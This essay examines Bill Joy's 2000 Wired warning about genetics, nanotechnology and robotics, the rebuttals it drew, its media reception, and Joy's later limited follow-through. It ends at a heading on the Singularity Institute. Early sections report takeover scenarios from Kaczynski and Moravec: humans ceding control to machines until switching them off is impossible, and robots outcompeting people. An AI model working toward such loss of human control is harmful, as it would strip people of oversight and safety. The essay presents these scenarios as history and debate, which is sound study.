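# Bill Joy's 2000 warning about technology, and whether persistence mattered more than prominence

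## What Bill Joy argued in April 2000

Bill Joy, an American computer engineer and then chief scientist of the computer and software company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in the April 2000 issue of the magazine Wired. He argued that three technologies could end the human species: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. He called the three GNR and proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous parts of them.

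The press took up the warning at once, but Joy founded no organization to continue the work. In the same year, a few little-known people around Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that kept working on the dangers of artificial intelligence until famous people took up the issue. Concern about those dangers may have lasted because small groups kept working on them, because prominent people eventually gave their public support, or because the machines themselves improved.

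Testing those explanations requires defining a few terms. Prominence is the standing a person already has with the press, fellow experts and officials when giving a warning. Persistence is work on one issue by the same people or organization over many years, whatever attention it gets. Follow-through is the staff, money, publications, meetings or campaign that follow a warning. A one-off warning is a public warning whose author sets up no organization, research programme or campaign to continue it. An issue sticks if it keeps paid workers, regular funding and a place in the policies of companies or governments after the news coverage ends.

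### A warning from an insider

Joy became prominent by designing software and microprocessors. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote the text editor vi and other programs that grew into Berkeley Unix, a version of the Unix operating system. So many people wanted Berkeley Unix that he never finished his doctorate. In the early 1980s he joined the other founders of Sun, where he helped design three microprocessor architectures and worked on the ideas that became the programming language Java. In 1997 President Clinton appointed him co-chairman of the presidential committee on information technology, according to Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, which the Wild Duck Review published in 2000.

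Someone with Joy's record would normally argue for faster research. Wired was also an odd place to publish a warning about technology. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, pointed out that the magazine had been a cheerleader for the digital age for most of a decade, and that few readers had ever turned to it for calls to slow down. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, thought the warnings drew attention because of who Joy was. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that they were not entirely new but came from one of the country's leading technologists, much as mild criticism of capitalism had drawn notice when it came from the currency speculator George Soros.

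### The argument, step by step

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference. In the hotel bar, Kurzweil argued to the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that robots could never be conscious. Joy had always considered such ideas science fiction, but now someone whose inventions he respected was presenting them as a near-term forecast. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage troubled him more than the rest.

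The passage describes two possible outcomes if computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. In the first, people let the machines make their own decisions and gradually come to depend on them, without deliberately handing over power or having it seized. They accept the machines' decisions because the results are better, and eventually society grows so complex that people can't run it unaided and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines, no longer needs anyone else's labour, and may exterminate the rest or keep them contented like domestic animals. Readers learn only after turning the page that the author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the killings criminally insane but saw some merit in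 the reasoning, and he began handing the passage to friends to watch their reactions.

Joy found a similar argument in the work of Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who had written that biological species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. His example was South America's marsupials, which northern mammals wiped out within a few thousand years of a land bridge forming. He thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Joy then flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted more than anyone else's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

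Until 1999, Joy had expected Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, to run into physical limits around 2010. News of progress in molecular electronics, where single molecules serve as circuit elements, changed his mind. He now expected at least thirty more years of improvement, with computers by 2030 a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. (A millionfold gain over thirty years is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months.) He wrote that this would be enough to build what Kurzweil and Moravec had imagined.

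This step has less support than it seems to. Computing power is not intelligence, and Joy relies on Kurzweil and Moravec to get from one to the other, although in decades of designing software and processors he had never felt he was designing a machine that thinks. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos argued in a reply, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, that faster chips need not become smarter, let alone able to copy themselves.

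Self-replication links the three technologies. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered virus, molecular machine or robot that can copy itself may multiply the harm from a single mistake or crime. Joy knew runaway copying from computer networks, where at worst it disables machines or takes down a network. With these technologies, the copies would be loose in the physical world. For genetics, he pictured the "white plague" of a Frank Herbert novel, a disease that a maddened molecular biologist creates for revenge. For nanotechnology, he borrowed Eric Drexler's "gray goo" scenario, in which assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that copy themselves, spread out of control and reduce the biosphere to dust. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* had first made Joy enthusiastic about the field. For robotics, he imagined an intelligent robot that makes evolved copies of itself, and he thought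 it was a small step from one such robot to a robot species.

Joy then considered who could do the damage. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. GNR would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," Joy wrote, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction." Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, in peacetime and with no government in charge of the whole effort. He told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome nobody had foreseen.

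Joy cited other people's estimates of humanity's chances, but offered no figure of his own and no calculation that would produce one. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, a self-described optimist, gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving.

Joy also did not trust scientists to stop by themselves. He spent several pages on the Manhattan Project, which began out of fear that Hitler would get the bomb. Joy thought it continued after Germany's surrender mostly because of momentum. The postwar plan to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency failed at the United Nations, and the arms race followed.

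Joy reached his proposal by ruling out the alternatives. Some people suggested leaving Earth, but he objected that most of humanity would stay behind and that the danger might follow the rest. Others suggested shields. Drexler wanted an active nanotechnological shield to serve as a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but such a shield could malfunction and attack the biosphere, as in an autoimmune disease. Joy thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots faced similar difficulties, could not be ready in time, and would be at least as dangerous to develop as the original threat. The only realistic course he saw was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

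### How much of it was about intelligent machines

Later readers tend to remember the essay either as an early warning about AI or as the gray goo article, and different parts of it fit each description. The opening is about machines and discusses Kurzweil, Kaczynski, Moravec and Hillis in turn. The title comes from that strand. But when Joy goes through the technologies one at a time, he gives robotics four paragraphs, genetic engineering eight and nanotechnology about fourteen. His discussion of remedies also focuses less on machines. The one he examines in detail is Drexler's shield against dangerous nanotechnology, and the treaty he holds up as a model covers biological weapons.

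The two halves of Joy's argument don't quite fit together. The drift into dependence that Kaczynski described requires only that millions of people make convenient choices, not self-replication or a lone malefactor. "Knowledge alone" describes a home-made pathogen much better than a slow surrender to helpful machines. Joy also had no proposal for making an intelligent machine safe. He mentioned, with evident disbelief, Moravec's idea of passing laws that require robot industries to be "nice", and he put Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in a footnote. A reader who wanted to work on making such a machine safe would have found no research question in the essay to start from.

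### What relinquishment would require

Joy asked first for verification. If companies and governments promise not to develop something, others must be able to check, and he thought checking gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons had been comparatively easy to verify, since military and civilian uses were reasonably separable and inspectors could measure radioactivity. Verification would be harder for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), where inspectors would have to examine computer networks as well as laboratories, on an unprecedented scale. Companies would also need new intellectual property protections before they opened their files. Joy conceded that people would resist the loss of privacy and freedom of action.

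Joy next asked scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations, even at great personal sacrifice. He was following Hans Bethe, a senior surviving member of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction.

As evidence that any of this could succeed, Joy cited the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made unilaterally and without preconditions. By his account, officials saw that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so a country that develops them first arms its future enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed.

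The reasoning behind the US decision to give up biological weapons applies well to GNR. A rich country has a selfish motive for restraint when a technology is expensive to invent and cheap to copy, and GNR fits that description by Joy's own account. The policy is a much weaker precedent. The United States gave up a weapon that only the military used, without losing an industry or giving up microbiology. That supports renouncing a particular use, whereas Joy was asking for limits on knowledge. The verification record is also weak. The 1972 convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it, so Joy's call for a regime "similar to that for biological weapons" assumed a model that hardly existed.

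A larger gap is that he wrote of relinquishing "certain" GNR technologies but never listed them. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He suggested that humanity would understand which technologies to relinquish if it could first agree on what it wanted. Much of the argument that followed was between people who had assumed different lists.

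### Would society apply the brakes anyway?

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied that Joy had tunnel vision because he saw the technology coming but left out everything that normally gets in its way. In 1974 experts were still predicting some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100 because of protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties. Genetically modified food had looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until it met boycotts and lawsuits. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of their reply, reported that licensing StarLink, an engineered corn, had earned its maker less than $1 million, while the cleanup was costing the firm hundreds of millions.

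They also attacked Joy's central argument, writing that replication is never autonomous because whatever copies itself depends on surroundings that feed it. A virus that is too efficient kills its host and so loses its means of spreading. They expected artificial replicators to start out feeble, in conditions that people could carefully control. They also thought computer science was nearly as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning, language or common sense. At a robotics conference they cited, held at MIT in 2000, experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, and their collective answer was zero. This all described the machines of 2000 fairly enough, but it was the part of their case most vulnerable to later progress.

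Joy partly answered this objection when he told Walker that institutions matter but that the necessary ones did not exist, because technology was moving about a thousand times faster than the culture that has to make collective decisions about it. His essay supplies the rest of the answer. Public pressure can work on nuclear plants because they are few, large and visible, and on a seed company because its customers can boycott it, but neither is true of a small group with a laboratory and no customers. This reply is strong for engineered disease but weaker for nanotechnology, which, as Brown and Duguid observed, nobody yet knew how to build in practice.

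The two sides were closer than their tone suggests, because Brown and Duguid also wanted new institutions. They had little faith in asking principled individuals to refuse dangerous work, and pointed to the surge of new associations in early twentieth-century America and to the regulatory bodies of the atomic age. They argued that a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts by prompting society to organize. But someone has to do the organizing, and Brown and Duguid complained in their first reply that prophets like Joy think little about how to respond to their own alarm.

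### Defence and selective limits

Kurzweil's objection has extra weight because he accepted most of Joy's premises. He said he often ended up defending Joy against commentators who thought the dangers were unfeasible. He disagreed with Joy's proposed remedy, and described the disagreement as one about "granularity".

Kurzweil argued that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology can't work, because miniaturization leads to it and many separate projects are moving in that direction for different reasons. He said a ban would push the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the deadly expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organization, that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's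 "broadcast architecture", in which a device must get its copying instructions from a secure central server and so cannot replicate without permission. Regulators, police surveillance and technical defences would deal with the remaining risks.

Kurzweil offered computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. These artificial self-replicators had not existed a few decades earlier, and people once feared they would destroy the networks they lived in. He said the damage they caused had instead been worth much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. He added that lethal replicators would provoke a far more intense response.

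Joy answered that the defender has to be perfect. He told Walker that no single action can guard against all viruses, so each one has to be stopped, including those that nobody has seen yet. This is the problem with Kurzweil's figure, which compares total damage with total benefit. A network can lose machines every week and still be worth having, but for a threat that could kill everyone, the average hardly matters because the worst single case decides the outcome.

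Selective limits also fit some of the dangers better than others. Kurzweil himself said the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology as it stands, and biology was the threat he and Joy both expected first. He had even less to offer on robots. He repeated Joy's question about whether machines more intelligent than people would remain reliably friendly, but proposed nothing specifically to address it. Still, he had the better argument about how specific limits should be, because a laboratory can follow a rule against building free-living replicators but can't follow one against "certain kinds of knowledge" until someone says which kinds.

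### The cost of stopping

Max More, a philosopher who led a group of technological optimists, was angrier. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment both unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them wealth, health and weapons. If only the conscientious did so, they would be disarming unilaterally. People would also keep dying of diseases that the abandoned research might have cured. More described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" already happening, one person at a time, and said that survival alone was too small a goal.

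Virginia Postrel made the practical case against a ban in Reason's *Joy, to the World* that June. She argued that if anyone can do the work, enforcing a ban means watching every garage, basement and bathroom on the planet, and inspectors had trouble finding even twentieth-century weapons in countries whose rulers wanted to hide them. Joy had written about what would follow if the species could agree on its goals, and Postrel replied that it can't. Since nobody can foresee every hazard, she wanted as much knowledge as possible and a wide range of ways to recover from disaster. She noted that the United States gave up biological weapons but kept its Centers for Disease Control and continued vaccinating its troops.

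Joy himself listed many of the technologies' benefits, including cures for most diseases, cheap solar power and longer lives, but he thought the risk of extinction outweighed them. On this reasoning, relinquishment is worthwhile if the amount by which it lowers the chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of everything extinction would destroy, exceeds the value of the cures and comforts forgone. Because extinction would destroy so much, even a small reduction in risk would be enough. More compared this argument to Pascal's wager, which makes belief in God the best bet by attaching an infinite penalty to unbelief. His main objection was that relinquishment would not lower the risk and might raise it, because a global ban has practically no chance of success and a partial one makes disaster more likely. The dispute is therefore much more about whether relinquishment would work at all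 than about how many cures it would prevent.

Joy answered people who held that nobody can choose technology's course. He told the online magazine Salon that people had designed the American constitution and economic system on purpose and could again choose what was in their interest. T0Morrow (2000) quoted the remark in a mailing-list post, *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*, and replied that Joy misunderstood how unplanned orders arise. The remark does show that people sometimes design institutions, but not that six billion people can agree on one.

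A better defence starts from Postrel's own premise that these technologies will be open to just about anyone. If so, a ban can't hold once they are cheap, but the danger she described would be just as great, so any limit has to come early, while the work still needs scarce skill and equipment. Joy made much the same argument when he wrote that ideas can't be put back in the box and that the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching". Dertouzos's objection applies to this version too. He wrote that people still can't say whether the car has been good or bad on balance, yet Joy wanted them to judge inventions in advance. But Joy only needed a way to identify the few inventions that copy themselves and kill, a list that might have been short, though he didn't draw one up.

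### The last page

Some who rejected Joy's analysis were still glad he had spoken. Sid Karin, who directed a national supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of the essay and asked why Joy had named only these three technologies when computing already raised hard questions about privacy. But he thought Joy had begun "an invaluable discussion" that engineers had a professional duty to join.

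On the last page, Joy wrote that his immediate hope was to take part in a much larger discussion, with people from many backgrounds, in settings with no bias for or against technology. He had already raised the issues at two events of the Aspen Institute, which holds seminars for leaders in business and public life. He had also proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences add these issues to what it already did with the Pugwash Conferences, the meetings on arms control that scientists have held since 1957. He wrote that Pugwash had started about fifteen years too late, and that further delay on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics seemed unacceptable.

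Joy planned to go on making software more reliable. He would feel morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that this work made the world more dangerous, and he could now imagine that day coming. The page mentions no budget, staff or founding date, and the Academy was to run the one standing programme he had in mind.

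## The publicity of 2000 and what Joy did next

Many people heard about the essay before they could read it. On Sunday 12 March 2000, the day before the April issue of Wired went on sale, Garreau (2000) reported in the Washington Post, in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, that Joy thought new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy, who had worked on the essay for six months, told Garreau that he meant it to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Stewart Brand, an internet pioneer, called Joy "the adult in the room." That same morning, a reader posted Garreau's story to SL4, a mailing list about advanced artificial intelligence.

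The comparison with Einstein leaves out that his letter was effective because it went to Roosevelt, who had the power to appoint a committee and did so. Joy addressed the general public, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the one body he had in mind for the job, had no obligation to answer him.

### Five days in March

Markoff (2000) followed in the New York Times on the Monday. Like Kurzweil, he thought the warning stood out because of who was giving it. He also noticed Joy's fairly cheerful cover article, "Digital Wonders", in the 6 March issue of Fortune. Joy explained that the Fortune piece dealt with short-term issues in the computer industry and the Wired essay with long-term forces that would be harder to control. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave from his job as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there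 had been technology, because change frightens them. Joy himself told Markoff he doubted that anyone could rein in commercial development, which is strange given that he was about to publish a call for relinquishment.

By Tuesday the story had reached Canada, where the Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) followed the Reuters wire story closely, in places word for word. Counting the newspapers that covered Joy would therefore overstate how many reporters had looked into what he said. The Globe's version includes reactions from executives at PC Forum, an industry conference in Arizona. Steve Kirsch, who had founded the search company Infoseek, thought science was often moving too slowly and gave embryonic stem-cell research as his example. Steve Larsen, a marketing executive at a software firm, agreed with Joy that technologists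 don't bother to understand the long-range implications of their work.

In the same week, between 13 and 17 March, Joy appeared on NPR, CNN, CNBC, Fox News, Good Morning America, Charlie Rose's interview programme and Canada's CBC, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short item written in Colorado with some local pride. The item gives the essay's length as 20,000 words, as Markoff had, but the text has about 72,700 characters, or roughly 12,000 words. The wrong figure may have come from Wired's publicity, or one writer may have copied another.

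Virginia Postrel, writing in Reason, credited Wired's "hype machine" for much of this and called Joy a techno-celebrity of the first order. The dates support her point about the magazine. Markoff had interviewed Joy the week before publication, and Garreau's story came out before ordinary readers could buy the issue, so both men must have had the essay early. The interest may still have been genuine, but the first wave of coverage reflects a successful magazine launch as well as public alarm.

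### "No broad outpouring"

The trade press took the essay seriously but doubted the part about machines. On 17 March *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, an article on the British technology site The Register, called it a "landmark essay" that was well worth reading. But the article expressed "considerable cynicism" about whether a robotic world was possible in its readers' lifetimes, if at all. It cited the relative failure of artificial intelligence so far as a warning, and wondered whether someone might eventually prove that no machine can be more intelligent than its inventor. On Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, a discussion of the essay that opened on 21 March ran to about 400 comments.

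By early April, Joy had clearly not won over his own industry. *Valley to Bill Joy*, a Wired News report (Chaudhry, 2000), quoted him as saying, "There has not been a broad outpouring of concern within the industry." He added that ordinary people seemed more able to get the point. Hans Moravec told Chaudhry that people would inevitably turn into robots and that this was desirable. Ralph Merkle said relinquishment was impossible, and also foolish if other countries might develop the technology. John Koza, a professor who worked on genetic programming, said scientists had been through all these issues in the early 1990s.

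Jennifer Cobb, a theologian who had spent twenty years in the technology business, gave the most down-to-earth explanation. She said Silicon Valley was in a gold rush, and people there wanted to build companies and take them public as fast as possible. Cutting-edge research had also moved from laboratories into corporations, where profit was the motive. Joy complained instead about fatalism among scientists who assumed that it was all going to happen anyway.

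Joy had as much standing with the press as any engineer alive, and enough with officials to co-chair a presidential committee. His standing among experts came from operating systems and chips. It didn't give him authority with Merkle on nanotechnology or Moravec on robots, who had both thought about these subjects for longer. Prominence got him attention from seven broadcasters in five days, but the people best placed to work on the problem mostly told him he was wrong or late.

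### A talk a week

Joy continued to raise the issue after publishing the essay. On 4 May he spoke at Harvard under the title "The Internet, Genetic Engineering and Robotics: Are Humans an Endangered Species?" The ILOVEYOU computer virus was spreading around the world at the time, and he told the audience that someone might soon distribute a self-propagating bomb just as easily. Castillo reported in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* that Joy named genetically engineered pathogens as the most immediate threat and said the law would need a more precise distinction between speech and a weapon, perhaps through a constitutional amendment. He asked for more discussion but did not propose a governing body for technology. One listener, who ran a political satire website, praised him as a heretic against the religion of unplanned growth.

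In July Karin (2000) was still describing the buzz around the essay. Wired gave about ten pages of its July issue to replies from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) summarizes them and reports that most were favourable, which disappointed its writer, who had hoped to see Joy harshly criticized. The July issue isn't enough to establish whether the essay drew more mail than anything Wired had published before, as has been claimed, because the editors chose which letters to print. That comparison would require the number of letters received for this article and for earlier ones. The ten pages do show that the editors thought readers still cared about the essay three months later.

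By October Joy was giving a talk or publishing a follow-up article at least once a week, according to Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*. That would come to about thirty if he had kept it up since March. On 11 October he was due to open a year-long series on information technology and the social sciences at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with a lecture called "Science and Safety in the Information Age". In November the media magazine Brill's Content put him on its Influence List for 2000. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, read the essay because of the listing and was badly disappointed. Late that year The Sciences also published a letter from Joy, with a reply from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (Joy, Seeman and colleagues, 2000, *Say Ah!*). Joy spoke at Stanford in 2001.

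Thirty talks and articles in seven months came close to a campaign, which counts against calling the essay a one-off warning. But Joy was campaigning alone while working full-time at Sun, and each event reached a new audience that dispersed afterwards.

### Where the attention went

The closest thing to a yearly count of the coverage is a count of the word "nanotechnology". In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) searched the Lexis-Nexis database of newspapers and magazines and found 183 mentions in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. Joy's essay doesn't account for the whole rise. In 2000 the United States also launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme that started with $270 million and was also widely covered in newspapers. In 2002 the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a bestseller about a nanotechnology catastrophe.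 Bennett and Sarewitz guess that Joy's essay was perhaps as important as the initiative in setting off the rise.

The word "nanotechnology" became common while Joy's warning dropped out of the discussion. Promoters of the federal programme had just described nanotechnology as the launch pad of a new era, and a famous engineer who wanted to relinquish part of it was a serious embarrassment. Some scientists replied that self-replicating nanobots were impossible, so there was nothing to worry about. Other supporters of the field said nobody could stop the research, so society would have to cope with the results. Bennett and Sarewitz judged that, after the initial flurry of attention, this criticism kept the scenario Joy had taken from Eric Drexler out of most mainstream accounts of nanotechnology's possible effects on society.

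Bennett and Sarewitz also had a theory about why the critics were so energetic. If runaway replicators are possible, relinquishing some research is sensible. Scientists find relinquishment unthinkable, so they have to conclude that the replicators are impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz admit that this is speculation, and it is a little too neat, because a conclusion can suit a scientist and still be correct. The episode does show that Joy's opponents had a funded programme with a director and a Nobel prizewinner on their side, while nobody was paid to answer them on Joy's behalf when they said gray goo was impossible.

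Most of the coverage that replaced the warning was business news. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* describes a survey of American nanotechnology coverage, which found that over half of it ran in the business pages. Almost 71 percent of the items mentioned at least one benefit of nanotechnology, and 24 percent mentioned a risk. The most frequently cited risk was losing money on an investment.

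Interest in Joy himself returned briefly in September 2003, when he resigned from Sun. The following week he looked back at the essay on public radio, in WBUR's *The Future of Technology* (2003). Fortune ran a long interview that was mainly about Microsoft, computer viruses and Sun's prospects. In both pieces the news was a famous engineer's resignation, and the warning was by now part of his biography.

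### The Academy, the op-ed and the book

The Aspen Institute gave Joy audiences. The programme he had proposed to the American Academy was meant to be more permanent, but it seems never to have started. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), an interview for Wired that December, Joy still held up the nuclear work of the Pugwash meetings as the example to follow. He said that an essential step would be for international organizations to take a lead in promoting ethical behaviour among scientists. He spoke of this as something yet to happen and didn't mention an Academy programme, though this was the obvious moment to do so if one had started.

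The American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted Joy's whole essay in its policy yearbook for 2001 and gave a major section to the debate, according to Foresight Institute's *AAAS examines impacts of nanotechnology* (2001). The yearbook reviewed the year 2000.

Joy's suggestions about what to do received less attention than his warning, which seven broadcasters carried. He told Reiss that the most interesting criticisms had concerned what needed to be done. When Reiss pointed out that he hadn't written about that, Joy replied that a set of solutions would have made the essay less striking. So he left them out at least partly to get the essay noticed, and it worked. He published a short list of suggestions as a Washington Post op-ed soon after the essay, and he wished it had received more attention.

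The book took up much more of his time. In the Fortune interview *Joy After Sun* (Schlender, 2003), Joy divided his career into six phases, the sixth being the aftermath of the Wired article and his attempt to expand it into a book. He said it had "really sucked up a lot of time" over the previous couple of years. That same month he told a reporter that the book was "in remission" and that he had no manuscript he was pleased with, according to a news story quoted in the blog post *Sun Microsystems' Co-Founder and Chief Scientist Resigns* (2003).

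In December he told Reiss more exactly what had gone wrong. He had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made unnecessary. The second gave advice on what to do, but he wasn't satisfied with the advice. "You don't get two shots at something like this, so I'm holding off," he said. He stood by everything in the essay except the title, which Wired had chosen. Reiss suggested that a cynic would say the essay's main result was Joy's appearance in an Audi advertisement with the names of two Sun products painted on his face.

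### Bird flu and venture capital

Joy's next efforts were narrower and more practical. In 2005 he and Ray Kurzweil wrote a joint op-ed against the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The two men had disagreed in 2000 about how much research to give up, but both could object to publishing the genome of one deadly virus without asking anyone to abandon genetics. This was Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, and Joy's agreement to it suggests that he had moved some way towards Kurzweil's position, or at least that he had found a version of his own proposal that somebody could carry out.

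He also went into venture capital. In 2003 he said that he often talked with John Doerr of the Silicon Valley firm Kleiner Perkins about backing his next commercial interest. By 2006 he was working there, and the firm announced a $200 million fund for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. In *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), a New Scientist interview at the TED conference in California, Joy said the fund was starting with bird flu. He wanted several antiviral drugs, better surveillance of outbreaks, rapid diagnostic tests and new kinds of vaccine that companies could manufacture quickly. The firm had also set aside $100 million for new materials for clean water, energy and transport, and he was enthusiastic about carbon nanotubes. These are a form of nanotechnology, but they don't copy themselves, so his enthusiasm didn't contradict the essay.

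Whether the biodefence fund counts as follow-through depends on which part of Joy's warning is meant. The fund was a large sum aimed at the kind of disaster he had considered most immediate since at least his Harvard speech. Huang described it as Joy putting his message into action. A vaccine that a factory can produce in weeks would help against an engineered virus as well as a natural one.

But the fund was paying for defences, and the essay had argued that defences against engineered organisms couldn't be ready in time. Joy had not really changed his mind about that. He told Huang that if people of bad intent got the same tools, he didn't know how anyone would defend themselves, and that scientists had to stop publishing the genetic sequences of pathogens. A venture fund can't bring about that kind of restraint, because its managers have to choose companies that may make a profit. Bird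 flu was also frightening governments and investors in 2006 for reasons unrelated to the Wired essay, so a similar fund might well have appeared even if Joy had never written it. The fund can fairly be counted as follow-through on one of the three technologies he had warned about, in a form that Kurzweil had recommended and Joy had once thought hopeless. It did nothing about relinquishment or intelligent machines.

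By then Joy had nearly stopped talking about the machines. The essay's case about robots rested on computers becoming a million times as powerful by 2030. In 2003 he told Reiss that conventional silicon would improve for at least another decade, by a factor of 100, and that Moore's law might stop being true around 2014. He described the gain as a chance to write better software. In 2006 he expected another factor of 100 by about 2020, a doubling roughly every two years, compared with every eighteen months in the essay. He hoped to see ten-dollar computers in schools, which he called a great force for peace. Huang asked him whether the human race would survive the next hundred years. Joy said he didn't believe it would become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess." In March 2000 the Washington Post had introduced him as a man who feared something like extinction within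 two generations.

The essay had proposed limits on knowledge, but Joy now wanted to make companies insure against catastrophes their products might cause. Insurers would charge the most for the most dangerous products, and companies would withdraw those because they were no longer profitable. Joy described this to Huang as less regulation and more accountability. It would be far easier to write into law than relinquishment, but it has two weaknesses. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the largest disasters are the ones nobody can insure, and a malicious individual with a downloaded gene sequence would not buy insurance.

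Joy's TED talk had the same milder tone. Singularity Weblog's *Bill Joy At TED* found it more even-handed than the essay, since he spent part of it on technologies that inspired him, and summed up its message as a call to proceed with caution. It described him as having gone from an apparent pessimist in 2000 to something like a cautiously optimistic agnostic.

### Why there was no organization

Joy's most candid explanation is that he had no prescription he believed in. That explains the unfinished book very well, but it's a weaker reason for not founding an institute, because people start institutes to look for answers they don't have yet. When he said he wouldn't get two shots, he was thinking like an author with one big book to write. A small group can publish a poor first attempt, take the criticism and publish a better one the next year. Three years after complaining to Walker that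 the necessary institutions were missing, Joy was still working on the problem by himself.

Joy was living in New York at the time of the 11 September attacks. Sun had a floor in one of the buildings that came down, and a friend of his was on one of the planes. The attacks changed what he thought the public needed to hear. His biggest worry in 2000 had been that people weren't paying attention. Now they were, but he thought they had drawn the wrong lessons and were giving up civil liberties for a war on terrorism. The attacks can explain why he dropped the first manuscript, but not why he had founded nothing in the eighteen months between the essay and the attacks, when interest was at its height.

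He also blamed the government, telling Reiss that nothing would get done as long as the Bush administration was in power. But Bill Clinton was president for the first ten months after the essay came out, and Joy had been co-chairman of Clinton's committee on information technology. In 1999, as Bennett and Sarewitz note, that committee had recommended adding research on "socioeconomic impacts" to the federal programme for information technology, so Joy had seen how a new line of research gets onto a government's list. The administration was also not much of an obstacle if Joy meant what he told Reiss next, that he didn't want the government to do the job at all and that scientists had to police themselves.

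The market is a better excuse. Joy said that investors kept funding genomics, nanotechnology and robotics because they wouldn't have to pay for the damage if something went wrong. As Cobb had pointed out, the technology boom in the spring of 2000 also gave almost everyone Joy knew professionally a reason not to listen. That would have made it hard to recruit in Silicon Valley but not elsewhere, and after the crash there were plenty of unemployed engineers.

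Joy never said that he had considered starting an organization and decided against it, so anything further is inference. He told Reiss that the ideal team was the size of a lunch table and that its members should have lunch instead of meetings. When he left Sun, he wanted to write software "in a team of one". Someone with those preferences would probably not have wanted to run a think tank. But an organization could have been small, since the Singularity Institute began in 2000 with only a few people. Joy also knew how to set one up, because he had moved to Aspen in 1989 and started a small research laboratory there for Sun. Money can't have been the difficulty either. At the end of 2003, Danny Hillis's company was building him a meditation wall for his New York apartment, eight feet high and twelve feet wide, out of overlapping projectors.

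He told Reiss that he tried to work on things that wouldn't happen unless he did them. By that standard, an institute on the dangers of GNR was an excellent candidate in 2000, and it is a little surprising that he didn't see it that way. He may have thought that he only needed to raise the alarm and that the Academy, the scientific societies or the government would do the rest. His description of the essay as "public penance" for his success fits that reading, because he saw it as a way of giving something back, which he could do without taking on a second career.

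The result for other people is easier to establish. Most of the 85 readers in the July issue of Wired sided with Joy, as did some of the students at Harvard. They could agree with him, write to the magazine or go to the next lecture, but he gave them no fund to support, post to apply for or newsletter to read. When Dixon wanted to tell people in Princeton where to follow Joy's articles and talks, he sent them to the page on Joy in the media section of Sun's corporate website.

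## The case for persistence: the Singularity Institute from 2000 to 2014

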